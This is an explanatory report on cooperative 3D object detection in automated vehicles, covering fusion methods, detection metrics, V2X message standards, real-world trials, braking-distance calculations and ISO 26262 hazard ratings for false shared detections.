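# Cooperative 3D object detection in automated vehicles: deploying it safely when shared data may be false

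## How vehicles detect objects together

Cooperative 3D object detection lets an automated vehicle locate other road users with both its own sensors and data from nearby vehicles or roadside sensors. It is part of cooperative perception, which many papers call "collaborative" or "collective" perception. The vehicle that receives the data and decides how to drive is the ego vehicle, and any vehicle or roadside unit that supplies data is a sender. Senders transmit data by V2X ("vehicle-to-everything") radio, either directly or through a mobile network.

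Suppose an ego vehicle is driving at 50 km/h towards a van parked at the right-hand kerb. A pedestrian just beyond the van, 25 m ahead, is about to cross, but the van hides them from all of the ego vehicle's sensors. An oncoming car 40 m ahead has a clear view of the pedestrian. If that car shares its data, the ego vehicle can slow down before the pedestrian steps out. If the shared data are false, the ego vehicle may brake unnecessarily or fail to brake for a pedestrian.

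### From laser pulses to boxes

Most research on cooperative detection uses LiDAR, a sensor that fires short laser pulses and times their echoes. An echo that returns after 100 nanoseconds comes from a surface 15 m away. The distance and direction give one point in space, and the sensor records the strength of the echo. A typical LiDAR sweeps its surroundings ten times a second, and each sweep, or frame, produces a cloud of tens of thousands of points. The pulses stop at the first solid surface, so in the street scene the sensor records many points on the near side of the van and none on the pedestrian behind it.

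A neural network turns the point cloud into boxes around objects. The most common design, PointPillars, divides the ground into a grid of vertical columns and summarises the points in each column as a list of numbers. Further layers combine neighbouring columns into a feature map, a grid of numbers laid out like a plan of the street. *Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement* (Yazgan, Mueller and Zoellner, 2026) uses columns 0.4 m square. Its network then shrinks the grid fourfold in each direction, so each cell of the feature map covers 1.6 m by 1.6 m and holds 256 numbers, which have no fixed meaning outside the network that produced them.

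For each cell of the feature map, the last layers output a confidence score and a bounding box, which consists of three numbers for position, three for size and one for heading. Neighbouring cells often produce boxes for the same object, so a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box in each overlapping group and deletes the others.

### Scoring a detector

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with labelled boxes around the real objects. They measure agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the volume that two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover together. IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. For a car 4 m long and 2 m wide, a box 1 m too far forward has an IoU of 0.6, and a box 1 m too far to the side has an IoU of about 0.33. The same error lowers IoU more for a smaller object. For a pedestrian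 in a box 0.6 m wide, a sideways error of 0.3 m reduces the IoU to about 0.33.

A benchmark sets a threshold, usually 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and counts a detection as correct if its IoU reaches it. Precision is then the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. A detector that reports boxes at lower confidence finds more objects but also makes more false reports. Average precision (AP) condenses this trade-off into one number. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) uses a common version with eleven levels of recall:

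AP = (1/11) × [p(0) + p(0.1) + p(0.2) + … + p(1)]

Here p(r) is the highest precision the detector reaches at a recall of r or more. Suppose four pedestrians are present and the detector reports four boxes. In order of confidence, the first, second and fourth are correct. Then p is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, 0.75 from there up to a recall of 0.75, and 0 beyond that because the detector misses one pedestrian. AP is (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.75 + 3 × 0)/11, or 0.68, which some papers write as 68. mAP is the mean AP over several object classes.

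AP gives every object in a class the same weight, so it indicates little about danger. The score of 0.68 is the same whether the detector missed the person behind the van or someone standing 80 m away on the far pavement.

### Three things a sender can transmit

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, wrote the whole process as one formula, and Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, kept it. Without the frame numbers it reads:

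y = g(f(V), f(A), f(X₁), …, f(Xₙ))

V is the ego vehicle's own sensor data, A is the data of one particular sender, and X₁ to Xₙ are the data of the other senders. In both papers the sender of A is the attacker, but the formula also holds for an honest sender. Each vehicle processes its data with the function f before sharing, and the ego vehicle then uses the function g to produce y, the list of boxes. In the street scene, V contains no points on the pedestrian, so if the oncoming car is the only sender, all information about the pedestrian in y comes from f(A).

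Whatever a sender transmits, the ego vehicle must first move it into its own coordinates. Each vehicle estimates its position and heading, usually from satellite navigation and motion sensors, and the sender includes its estimate in the message. The ego vehicle then computes

position in ego coordinates = R × (position in sender coordinates) + t

where R rotates by the difference between the two headings and t is the sender's position relative to the ego vehicle. Say the oncoming car is 40 m ahead and 3.5 m to the left, and its LiDAR places the pedestrian 15 m ahead and 6.5 m to *its* left. The two cars face opposite ways, so R reverses both directions. The pedestrian is 40 − 15 = 25 m ahead of the ego vehicle and 6.5 − 3.5 = 3 m to its right. Time stamps let the ego vehicle pair frames that belong together, but only roughly, because LiDARs on different vehicles do not start their sweeps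 at the same moment.

**Early fusion** combines raw points, so f does almost nothing and g is the entire detector. The ego vehicle shifts and rotates the received points, adds them to its own cloud and runs the detector once. The pedestrian now appears in the cloud, with every point coming from the other car's LiDAR. *LR-V2X* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of a raw frame in two real-world datasets at about 1.0 MB for DAIR-V2X, which was recorded at intersections, and about 2.4 MB for V2X-Real. At ten frames a second, that is about 80 and 190 Mbit/s. *V2X-DSC* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the older DSRC radio system carries about 10 Mbit/s, and direct cellular V2X (C-V2X) carries 50 to 100 Mbit/s, which all neighbouring vehicles must share.

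**Intermediate fusion** combines feature maps, so f is the front of the network and g is the rest. The ego vehicle rotates and shifts the received grid, interpolates between cells, and merges the result with its own grid cell by cell. A simple method, F-Cooper, keeps the larger value. Newer methods mostly use attention, in which the network computes the weight of each sender's cell from the feature maps. The last layers then predict boxes from the merged map.

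Uncompressed feature maps can be much larger than raw point clouds, although papers often describe them as smaller. Zeng and colleagues calculate that a map of 256 by 256 cells, with 64 32-bit numbers in each cell, takes about 16 MB per frame, or more than 1 Gbit/s. The uncompressed maps in Yang and colleagues' comparison take 8 MB, eight times the size of the raw DAIR-V2X point cloud. The saving comes from compression, which can reduce the size drastically. Yazgan and colleagues send a coarse version of the whole map plus fine detail for the cells that matter most to detection, and encode both as references to a shared table of 64 patterns. Their messages on DAIR-V2X take 1.87 KB and give an AP of 0.74 at IoU 0.5, compared with 0.72 for the uncompressed 6.3 MB map.

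*SimBEV2X* (2026) notes that intermediate fusion assumes all vehicles run an identical feature-extracting network, and that accuracy drops sharply if they do not. Some newer systems add adapters that translate between networks, but manufacturers still have to agree on what the adapters translate into.

**Late fusion** combines finished boxes. Each sender runs a complete detector, and g only has to convert the boxes to ego coordinates, match those that overlap and remove duplicates. A list of 150 boxes, at nine numbers of four bytes each, takes 5.4 KB. Vehicles of any make can take part. But a box list discards weak evidence. Two cars that each have a few points on a distant cyclist may both report nothing, even though the combined points would have been enough to detect the cyclist. Matching can also fail when position errors separate two boxes for the same car, which leaves the ego vehicle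 with two detections of it.

### How much sharing improves detection

Yang and colleagues compared the types on DAIR-V2X, where each scene has one vehicle and one roadside unit. The intermediate method is their own. The data rates are for ten frames a second.

| Data shared | Size per frame | Data rate | mAP at IoU 0.5 | mAP at IoU 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 59.3 | 49.7 |
| Raw points (early) | about 1.0 MB | 80 Mbit/s | 68.6 | 52.4 |
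| Compressed feature map (intermediate) | 128 KB | 10 Mbit/s | 76.2 | 57.7 |
| Boxes (late) | up to 5.4 KB | 0.4 Mbit/s | 66.3 | 55.7 |

Every type of fusion beats no sharing here, and intermediate fusion scores highest. The late-fusion results are inconsistent, though. In the paper's breakdown by distance, they are identical to the no-sharing results at short, middle and long range, yet the overall score for late fusion is six or seven points higher. Both cannot be right. Other studies report worse results for late fusion on real data. *ViCo3D* (2026) found that on DAIR-V2X, late fusion raised AP at IoU 0.3 but lowered it at 0.5 and 0.7, which it attributed to errors in the vehicles' estimated positions. On real intersections that were not in the training data, *UrbanIng-V2X* (2025) measured an mAP at IoU 0.5 of 18.3 without sharing, 22.8 with early fusion, 24.2 with F-Cooper and only 11.1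 with late fusion. Sharing boxes can therefore make detection worse than not sharing at all if the matching is poor.

Simulation gives much higher scores. The most common simulated dataset, OPV2V, has some 12,000 frames from the CARLA driving simulator, according to *WaveComm* (2026). Yazgan and colleagues reach an AP of 0.95 on it at IoU 0.5 and 0.87 at IoU 0.7, with messages of 2 KB. For a comparison with and without sharing, Zhao, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception*, used another simulated dataset, V2X-Sim, and two real ones. At IoU 0.5, sharing raised accuracy:

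- from 88.4 to 94.8 on V2X-Sim;
- from 68.5 to 75.6 on DAIR-V2X, for cars only and with their own division into training and test scenes;
- from 21.2 to 35.8 on V2X-Real, in results that the dataset's creators had published. Zhao and colleagues retrained the cooperative model and got 40.3.

These gains of 6 to 15 points are probably real, but their size depends heavily on the evaluation method. When Zhao and colleagues first tested on V2X-Real, they merged all classes into one, looked only at a smaller area, and found a gain of 1.6 points. The models also differed, so the change of method does not explain the whole gap. The gain also requires another vehicle or roadside unit to send data, and in 27% of the frames in one part of V2X-Real, none was within 70 m.

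Headline figures for cooperative detection mostly measure how well it detects cars, and the evidence is even weaker for the pedestrian behind the van. OPV2V labels only vehicles. On V2X-Real, Zhao and colleagues' retrained model scored 64.8 for vehicles and 23.4 for pedestrians, with sharing. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, *UrbanIng-V2X* reports a pedestrian AP of 0.7 out of 100 without sharing and 3.5 with early fusion. These scores are low partly because IoU is strict for small boxes. A detector that places a pedestrian 30 cm off can score a miss, though the error hardly matters for braking. But even at IoU 0.3, the best pedestrian score that *UrbanIng-V2X* reports for the methods above is 6.0.

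All these tests also assume that the data arrive in time. In *CooperScene*, Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026) drove three cars past a roadside unit, all with commercial C-V2X radios, and measured how well the data got through. Their transmission times imply an effective rate of roughly 1.6 Mbit/s for the methods that send the least data, far below the nominal capacity. At that rate, only about 20 KB arrives within one LiDAR cycle. V2VNet, which shares 10 MB per sender, would need more than a minute for a single frame. With three senders, its mAP at IoU 0.5 fell from 0.75 on a hypothetical unlimited network to 0.23 on the real one, about the same as a single car alone. CoSDH, which sends only selected regions at about 60 KB per sender, fell from 0.73 to 0.61. Object lists and the most strongly compressed feature maps fit easily into 20 KB.

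### What the message standards cover

*Collective Perception Service* (2023), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), defines a standard European format for sharing object lists, the collective perception message (CPM). A CPM contains the sender's position, a reference time and a list of objects. Each object has an identifier, a position and a measurement time. Speed, acceleration, heading, size and class are optional. Positions and speeds include an accuracy estimate at 95% confidence, and a class includes a probability. The sender may add a quality score from 0 to 15 for the likelihood that the object exists, based on how long ago it first detected the object, how confident its detector has been and how consistently it has detected the object.

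The message can also describe the type of each of the sender's sensors, the area it covers, and whether objects in that area block its view of what is behind them. The ego vehicle can use this information to work out which space is free. It draws lines from the sensor past the corners of each reported object and treats everything behind the object as unknown. The rest of the covered area is probably empty wherever no object is reported. Without the coverage data, the ego vehicle could not tell whether a list with no pedestrian on it meant that the kerb was empty or that the sensor pointed the other way.

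By default, a vehicle generates CPMs every 100 ms to 1 s, but it doesn't include every object in every message. Under the standard's inclusion rules, a car travelling at a steady speed and heading is included again once it has moved more than 4 m, which takes 0.29 s at 50 km/h, or after 1 s at most. The sender includes pedestrians, cyclists and animals when it first detects them, and again once any of them has been absent from its messages for half a second. Between reports, the ego vehicle has to extrapolate. Senders sign their messages under digital certificates, which prove that they have permission to send but not that the contents are true.

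The American counterpart is SAE J3224, *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (SAE International, 2022), whose sensor data sharing message also describes detected objects. Traffic Technology Today reported a trial at the University of Michigan's Mcity test track that used this format to broadcast pedestrian positions from video and LiDAR. Such broadcasts are needed because most pedestrians carry no V2X device and can't broadcast their own positions. A supplement for roadside detection of pedestrians and cyclists, J3224/1, was due in August 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *SAE VRU Standards Development*.

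Both standards thus cover object lists, the input to late fusion. ISO's *Sensor data interface for automated driving functions* includes a "feature level", but it covers data sent from a vehicle's sensors to its own fusion unit, not between vehicles. A standard for sharing feature maps would need to specify more than a message format, because a vehicle can interpret the maps only with a matching network.

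Security research has concentrated on other kinds of sharing. The four earlier attacks that Zhang, Zhang and Mao compare with their own all target feature maps, and one also targets raw points. Of the six earlier defences they compare, three inspect feature maps and three compare boxes. Researchers tend to skip attacks on late fusion because they are trivial, since the attacker only has to write a false box into the list. That is reasonable for a research paper, but it leaves anyone who deploys CPMs with attack results for a kind of sharing that their vehicles do not use.

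### Errors without an attacker

Honest data can be wrong too. The simplest cause is delay. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 m every second, so

13.9 m/s × 0.1 s = 1.4 m

and a report that is 100 ms old places that car 1.4 m behind its true position. For a car 4 m long this gives an IoU of 2.6/5.4, or 0.48, which already counts as a miss at a threshold of 0.5. The 298 ms that CoSDH needed to deliver one sender's data displaces the car by 4.1 m, its whole length.

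If the ego vehicle's software places a message from 100 ms ago relative to the vehicle's current position, without correcting for the vehicle's motion, the waiting pedestrian appears 1.4 m farther away than they are. Accurate clocks and positions prevent this error, but not one caused by a wrong heading. The oncoming car is about 16 m from the pedestrian, so a one-degree error in its heading shifts the pedestrian's apparent position by 0.3 m. At 50 m, the shift would be 0.9 m.

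Real datasets already contain such errors. According to Wu and colleagues, the reported timing differences between vehicles or roadside units are 30 to 50 ms in DAIR-V2X and two other widely used datasets. A vehicle at 50 km/h travels 0.4 to 0.7 m in that time. In *CooperScene*, they reduced misalignment by fitting the LiDAR point clouds onto each other, using the best frame they could find in each whole recording. A car in traffic cannot search future frames, so live alignment will probably be worse.

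Researchers deliberately added errors in several of the 2026 papers. In Zhao and colleagues' simulation, random position errors with a standard deviation of 0.6 m cut AP from 90 to 85. The score for Yazgan and colleagues' method fell from 0.74 to about 0.65 on DAIR-V2X with errors of 0.5 m and half a degree, and from about 0.95 to 0.83 on OPV2V with a delay of 200 ms. Lost radio packets have a similar effect. When Yang and colleagues deleted 90% of the shared data, their method's score dropped from 76.2 to 66.9 on DAIR-V2X, still above the 59.3 for a vehicle on its own. Moderate errors therefore remove much of the benefit of sharing, but not necessarily all of it.

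If the sender includes each object's speed, the ego vehicle can correct for delay by moving each object's estimated position forward at that speed. This works well for a car that holds its speed but badly for the pedestrian at the kerb, whose reported speed stays at zero until the ego vehicle receives a measurement taken after the first step.

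## Deciding how far driving may depend on shared detections

A false report of a pedestrian might light up a symbol on the dashboard, or it might make the car brake as hard as it can. The difference lies in how much authority the vehicle's designers give to shared data. There are four broad degrees of dependence:

- **Warning.** The data reach only a human driver, who drives or supervises the car.
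- **Hint.** The data can make the vehicle more cautious, for example by slowing it gently or pointing its own sensors at a particular spot, but never less cautious.
- **Control input.** The data can trigger hard braking or steering, or let the vehicle proceed where its own sensors can't confirm that the way is clear.
- **Sole perception.** The vehicle has no usable view of its own and drives entirely on outside data.

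The type of fusion limits the choice. With late fusion, the ego vehicle has its own list of boxes and can treat the received boxes differently. With early or intermediate fusion, one detector produces a single list from everyone's data, and the planning software cannot identify which boxes the vehicle would have found alone. If that list controls the brakes, the shared data are a control input, even if the designers meant them only as a hint. To use merged feature maps only as a hint, the vehicle has to run a second detector on its own sensor data, and the merged result may add objects to that detector's list but not delete any.

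Dependence on shared data is easy to overlook when the data show an empty road. Suppose the ego vehicle normally slows down for a parked van, but holds 50 km/h whenever an oncoming car reports nobody behind the van. The shared data never trigger the brakes, but they are still a control input, because the vehicle relies on them to detect any pedestrian there.

### Warnings and hints in use today

Volkswagen has built more than two million cars for Europe with Car2X, a Wi-Fi-based V2X radio with a range of up to 800 m. According to Volkswagen, it alerts drivers to hazards such as roadworks, emergency vehicles and the end of a traffic queue. Germany's motorway operator has equipped over 1,000 roadworks trailers to send such warnings, and Austria has roadside units along its whole motorway network. Volkswagen describes Car2X as exchanging warnings and vehicle positions, but does not mention CPMs.

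Collective perception messages (CPMs) still seem to be at the trial stage in Europe. *V2AIX* (2024), a dataset of V2X messages from real traffic, listed them among the message types still in preparation. Salzburg Research uses a junction with four LiDAR sensors and a roadside radio unit to study collective perception. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, an association of vehicle manufacturers and suppliers, requires cars with suitable sensors to share the objects they detect in its specification *Features* (2025). But manufacturers can choose which features to implement, and it is unclear whether any production car sends CPMs yet.

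A trial in Sydney sent collective perception messages (CPMs) at a junction in live traffic. *Final Report iMOVE CRC Project 1-063* (Shan, Worrall and colleagues, 2025) describes a roadside unit that detected vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists with LiDAR and broadcast them to a car with a human driver. When the driver was about to turn, the car combined the CPMs with traffic-light data and warned of pedestrians on the crossing. A false CPM could cause a needless warning or suppress a useful one, but the driver still had to look. The main danger of a warning system develops more slowly, as drivers may start to ignore warnings after many false ones, or stop checking the road themselves if the warnings are reliable.

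Volkswagen's production cars also use shared data as a hint. Travel Assist is an optional system that keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead, under the driver's supervision. It can respond to a Car2X message by slowing down for a queue that is not yet visible, but only within its normal limits.

The Sydney project's automated car used traffic-light messages in a similarly restricted way. It entered the junction only if

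message shows green AND own sensors show a clear path AND human supervisor confirms

A false red left the car at the stop line, and a false green had no effect unless the supervisor also made a mistake. Shan and colleagues planned for both. The possible causes they listed included "spoofing by a bad actor" and a position error that made the car read the signal for the wrong lane. The roadside CPMs did not affect this decision.

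However, the supervisor did more than double-check the messages, because before the project added them, only the supervisor knew what colour the light was. Without a supervisor, the same car would rely on the message alone for the colour, and a false green could send it through a red light. Removing the supervisor can thus make a car more dependent on a message even if the message and the software that reads it stay the same.

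### Trials that let shared data brake

China has invested heavily in roadside sensing through "vehicle-road-cloud integration", in which roadside equipment and cloud platforms supply data to vehicles, and the first 20 national pilot cities are now testing it. *2025车路云一体化年终总结* (拾元, 2025), a review of the programme's year, collected the views of ten managers and researchers. Sun Ning, who heads the company that runs Beijing's demonstration zone, said that cooperative automatic emergency braking avoided the obstacle every time in tests with 15 carmakers.

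That is a control input, but only in a trial, and the success rate was reported without the number of runs. Even 300 runs without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of 1%. Yao Danya, a professor at Tsinghua University, told the same reviewer that roadside detections are not yet accurate or stable enough to control vehicles directly, and that weather, surroundings and poor installation make real performance fluctuate. The Chinese standard Yao cited requires a position error of at most 0.5 m and a detection rate for objects of at least 99%, so a roadside unit that only just met it could still miss one object in a hundred. Mobile networks can also delay the data when many vehicles request it at once.

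In October 2026, *Japan's automakers turn to vehicle-road coordination to advance autonomous driving* (Chiang, 2026) reported that Nissan, Subaru and Toyota were using a trade show to demonstrate systems that combine on-board equipment with cloud data, sensors and communications. It is unclear how much control the outside data had over the vehicles. In Europe, the CAR 2 CAR specification requires a car's radio unit to pass received data to its automated driving system, to improve the system or let it operate in more places. The specification does not say what the driving system may do with the data.

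### Vehicles that drive on outside sensors alone

At BMW's Dingolfing plant in Germany, new cars drive themselves more than a kilometre from the assembly halls to the finishing area. LiDAR sensors along the route feed an external model of the surroundings, and an external planner controls the car's movements (BMW Group, *High-tech in production*). When the pilot began, a BMW project manager described the car as "more or less blind" (MotorwayAmerica, *BMW pilot project*). The system has since gained CE certification and entered series operation. By January 2025 it was also in use at Leipzig (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). BMW planned to extend it to Regensburg, Oxford and Debrecen, and expects on-board sensors to support the external ones in the long term.

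Bosch and Mercedes-Benz applied a similar idea to customers' cars. In the P6 garage at Stuttgart airport, the driver gets out and the car parks itself. Bosch's *Stuttgart airport set to welcome fully automated and driverless parking* describes cameras in the building that detect lanes and obstacles. German authorities approved the system for commercial use in 2022, and Bosch said in *World first* that it would soon be available for certain S-Class and EQS cars. The approval covered that one garage, according to Reuters' *Bosch, Mercedes-Benz to roll out fully-automated parking at Stuttgart Airport* (2022). It is unclear whether the service still operates in late 2026.

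Neither system is much of a precedent for a public street. The sensors are fixed, their operator knows exactly which area they cover, and the cars do not have to trust data from strangers' vehicles. Low speed also makes mistakes less dangerous. At 10 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² stops within 2 m. A hostile sender would still be a serious problem, because the car has no other evidence to check the data against.

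### Whether roadside sensing is worth its cost

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi service, appears to operate without shared detections. In February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas, according to its chief safety officer's *Written Testimony* to a US Senate committee (Peña, 2026). The testimony describes how Waymo assesses safety and mentions neither V2X nor roadside sensors. This omission doesn't rule out shared detections, but two press reports are consistent with Waymo not using them. In 2025 a Waymo engineering executive described the LiDAR and radar on the cars as "an additional safety net" (Fortune, 2025), and Semafor's *Waymo builds custom chip for robotaxi fleet* (2026) describes a processor for data from each car's own cameras, LiDAR and radar. Robotaxis also operate in China's pilot areas, including Shanghai's Lingang district, but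 it is unclear whether they use roadside detections.

Supporters of roadside equipment point to Wuxi, which has 6,253 installations covering 5,000 km of road. Yang Lei, chairman of a company involved in the project, told 拾元 that capacity at peak times had risen 17% and that congestion on main sections was 12 minutes shorter. Yang argues that cities should treat the equipment as public infrastructure and not expect a quick commercial return. In Shanghai, two companies have signed contracts for data services that reach more than 100,000 connected vehicles, so some customers will pay.

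Other interviewees were less positive. Wu Junxian, who manages the Shanghai company that sells this data, said a medium-sized pilot costs tens of millions of yuan a year to run, its economic benefit is hard to measure, and carmakers are reluctant to subscribe. Some cities have paused their projects. Liu Jinjing, a director of a similar company in Shenzhen, complained that blind construction leaves equipment idle. These admissions are notable because most interviewees work for organisations that depend on the programme.

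The Wuxi figures measure traffic flow, not how many crashes roadside detection prevents, and much of the improvement may come from the more than 4,000 signal-controlled junctions that the city also connected. A vehicle that is free to leave the equipped area must also be safe on roads without any equipment, so roadside sensors cannot replace the sensors on the car. They have to justify their cost through extra safety or convenience. This makes the case for equipping a whole city weak at present, though it is stronger for a few dangerous places. The opinion piece *自动驾驶车路协同为什么难推行?* (天天值得买, 2026) recommends starting with motorway ramps, tunnels, roadworks and busy junctions. It also notes that nobody has settled who pays for maintenance or who is liable when false roadside data contribute to a crash.

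### Stopping in time, and stopping for nothing

The safety benefit of an early detection can be large. Take a car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) that starts to brake 0.5 s after it first detects a pedestrian in its path, and then slows at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry, level road. It needs

stopping distance = v × t + v²/(2a) = 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9²/(2 × 8) = 6.9 + 12.1 = 19 m

If a parked van hides the pedestrian until the car is 15 m away, the car covers 6.9 m before it begins to brake and has 8.1 m left:

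impact speed = √(13.9² − 2 × 8 × 8.1) = 8 m/s, or 29 km/h

If another vehicle reports the pedestrian at 40 m, the car can stop 21 m short of them. A report at 25 m, the distance in the street scene, leaves a margin of 6 m. The car covers 6 m in 0.43 s, so a report delayed by more than that arrives too late to prevent the collision. CoSDH took 298 ms on the real radio network in *CooperScene*, which would use up about 4 m of the margin.

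Now suppose there is no pedestrian, and another car is following one second behind, with 13.9 m between the bumpers. The ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 12.1 m. The following driver takes 1.5 s to react, travels 20.8 m in that time, and then brakes equally hard. Only 5.1 m remains before the stationary ego vehicle:

impact speed = √(13.9² − 2 × 8 × 5.1) = 10.5 m/s, or 38 km/h

With a two-second gap, the follower would have stopped about 7 m short. Both calculations assume that the brakes reach full force immediately and that nobody swerves. Wet roads, a heavy vehicle or slow brakes would make the results worse.

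The ego vehicle has options between ignoring a report and braking fully. For example, it could slow gently at 2 m/s² and brake hard only if its own sensors see the pedestrian at 15 m. The table compares this hint with two control inputs. For the false report, the assumption is that the ego vehicle keeps slowing at the given rate until it stops.

| Response to the report | Real pedestrian, reported at 40 m | Real pedestrian, reported at 25 m | False pedestrian, follower 1 s behind |
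|---|---|---|---|
| None | hit at 29 km/h | hit at 29 km/h | no braking |
| Slow at 2 m/s² | stops 3.5 m short | hit at 15 km/h | follower must brake at 2.3 m/s² |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | stops 10.5 m short | stops 1.5 m short | follower must brake at 5.6 m/s² |
| Brake at 8 m/s² | stops 21 m short | stops 6 m short | hit at 38 km/h |

When a shared detection arrives early, using it as a hint to slow gently prevents the collision, and if the detection is false, the driver behind barely has to react. Stronger braking is useful when the detection arrives late, because slowing gently would then only reduce the impact speed. Range and delay therefore matter as much as detection accuracy in deciding how hard a vehicle may brake on shared detections. A system that usually reports hidden pedestrians at 40 m has little need for the authority to brake hard.

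Removing an object from the shared data does no harm if the vehicle already drives as though someone might be there. To be able to stop within 15 m under the same assumptions, the ego vehicle must pass the van at no more than 12 m/s (43 km/h). If it does so whether or not it receives any data, a missing report deprives it only of the extra margin the report might have provided. But if it stays at 50 km/h because the shared data show nobody behind the van, it will hit a pedestrian who steps out 15 m ahead at 29 km/h.

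Shifted objects can combine both problems. Moving a pedestrian's reported position from the road to the pavement has much the same effect as removing them, while moving a parked car's position into the lane creates an obstacle. Distance errors matter too. If a pedestrian is 25 m ahead but the sender reports 40 m, an ego vehicle braking steadily to stop 2 m before the reported position needs a deceleration of only 3.1 m/s². Without sensors of its own, it would reach the real pedestrian at 32 km/h. If its own sensors detect the pedestrian at 15 m and it then brakes fully, it stops with about 0.3 m to spare.

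### Recorded harm from unneeded braking

Unneeded braking by vehicles that relied on their own sensors has already hurt people. In May 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into the robotaxi developer Zoox after two of its automated test vehicles braked suddenly and motorcyclists hit them from behind. Both riders had minor injuries. Zoox later recalled 258 vehicles to correct unexpected hard braking.

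Driver assistance systems have drawn similar complaints on a larger scale. When NHTSA began examining automatic emergency braking in certain Honda CR-V and Accord cars in 2022, it had 278 complaints of braking for no apparent reason, six of which alleged a collision with minor injuries. In November of that year, a Tesla slowed abruptly in a tunnel on the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, causing an eight-vehicle crash that injured nine people. The driver told police that the car's "Full Self-Driving" software was active. This account alone doesn't establish that the software detected something that was not there, but the crash shows that one car slowing abruptly in dense traffic can cause a collision involving many others.

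A car that stops gently can still obstruct the road if it stays there. During a power cut in San Francisco, many Waymo vehicles stopped in the street. Waymo told California's utilities regulator that it knew of two cases in which emergency crews had to move its vehicles by hand. An attacker who can make vehicles stop repeatedly might be able to block a road without causing a collision.

It is unclear whether falsified shared perception data has ever caused a crash on a public road. There have been few situations in which it could, because production cars mostly use shared data to trigger warnings or mild slowing. Investigators would also struggle to trace such a crash unless the vehicle had stored the messages it received. Even an absence of known crashes would therefore be weak evidence that shared data is safe to use for vehicle control.

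### Rating the hazards

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when a system malfunctions. The manufacturer combines each malfunction with a driving situation, such as false braking with a car close behind, and rates the resulting event on three scales. In simplified form, with the standard's example values for exposure and controllability, these are:

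| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no injuries | practically never | generally controllable |
| 1 | light or moderate injuries | very rare | at least 99% of people can avoid the harm |
| 2 | severe injuries, survival probable | less than 1% of operating time | 90 to 99% can |
| 3 | life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or death | 1 to 10% of operating time | fewer than 90% can |
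| 4 | not used | more than 10% of operating time | not used |

Exposure measures how often the vehicle is in the driving situation, not how often the malfunction occurs. Controllability counts anyone who might prevent the harm, including the driver behind or the pedestrian. The standard then looks up an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. Its lookup table follows a simple sum:

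S + E + C = 7 for ASIL A, 8 for B, 9 for C and 10 for D

Any total of 6 or less, or a zero on any scale, means that ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

The table below applies this to the three false results for a driverless vehicle in city traffic. The ratings are illustrative, and another analyst could reasonably rate some of them one class higher or lower.

| False result | As a hint | As a control input |
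|---|---|---|
| Added: non-existent pedestrian, car one second behind | gentle slowing: S1, E4, C1 = QM | full braking: S2, E4, C3 = ASIL C |
| Removed: pedestrian behind a parked van | vehicle drives as it would alone: no added hazard | vehicle stays at 50 km/h: S3, E3, C3 = ASIL C |
| Shifted: oncoming car placed outside its true lane | gentle slowing at most: S1, E4, C1 = QM | vehicle steers into its path: S3, E4, C3 = ASIL D |

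For the added pedestrian, most of the change comes from controllability. A following driver who reacts after 1.5 s can easily match gentle slowing but cannot avoid hitting a car that brakes at 8 m/s². Severity is harder to judge. If a car hits an equally heavy stationary car at 38 km/h and the two move on together, each car's speed changes by about 19 km/h, and S1 might be defensible for belted occupants. S3 would be more appropriate for a motorcyclist, as in the Zoox crashes, and would raise the result to ASIL D. If the analyst kept S2 but found that a car followed this closely less than 10% of the time, the result would fall to ASIL B.

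The removed pedestrian rates S3 because an impact at 29 km/h can kill, particularly an older person, although most adults would survive. E3 reflects how often a city vehicle passes a hidden person who is about to step out. A lower exposure rating might be right for some routes.

Steering receives the highest rating because a head-on collision between two cars at 50 km/h can easily be fatal. The rating also assumes that shared data can override the ego vehicle's own view of the oncoming car. This is possible with merged feature maps, but a planner that always keeps the vehicle's own detections would avoid this particular event. The severity of such a collision is a good reason not to let the vehicle steer in response to shared data, even if it may brake in response to them.

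An ASIL applies to everything that the safe behaviour relies on. For ASIL D, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours of operation, and strict requirements for software development and testing. For ASIL C, the target is less than one in 10 million hours. If shared data are a control input and nothing else catches their errors, these requirements also apply to the sender's LiDAR, detector and positioning, which may come from another manufacturer and be several years old. The CAR 2 CAR specification requires cars to attach information that qualifies the shared content "from an ASIL perspective", and permission to do so depends on a Europe-wide certification scheme. The receiver could then at least identify the level to which the sender was built. This feature is only planned, and existing messages give an ego vehicle no equivalent assurance.

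ISO 26262 also allows a manufacturer to divide a requirement between independent elements. For example, an ASIL C requirement can become C for the vehicle's own perception and QM for the shared data, provided that the vehicle's own perception can meet the requirement alone. This works when the shared data serve only as a hint, but not for the pedestrian behind the van if the car passes at 50 km/h, because the car's own sensors cannot detect the person in time and it must rely entirely on the shared data.

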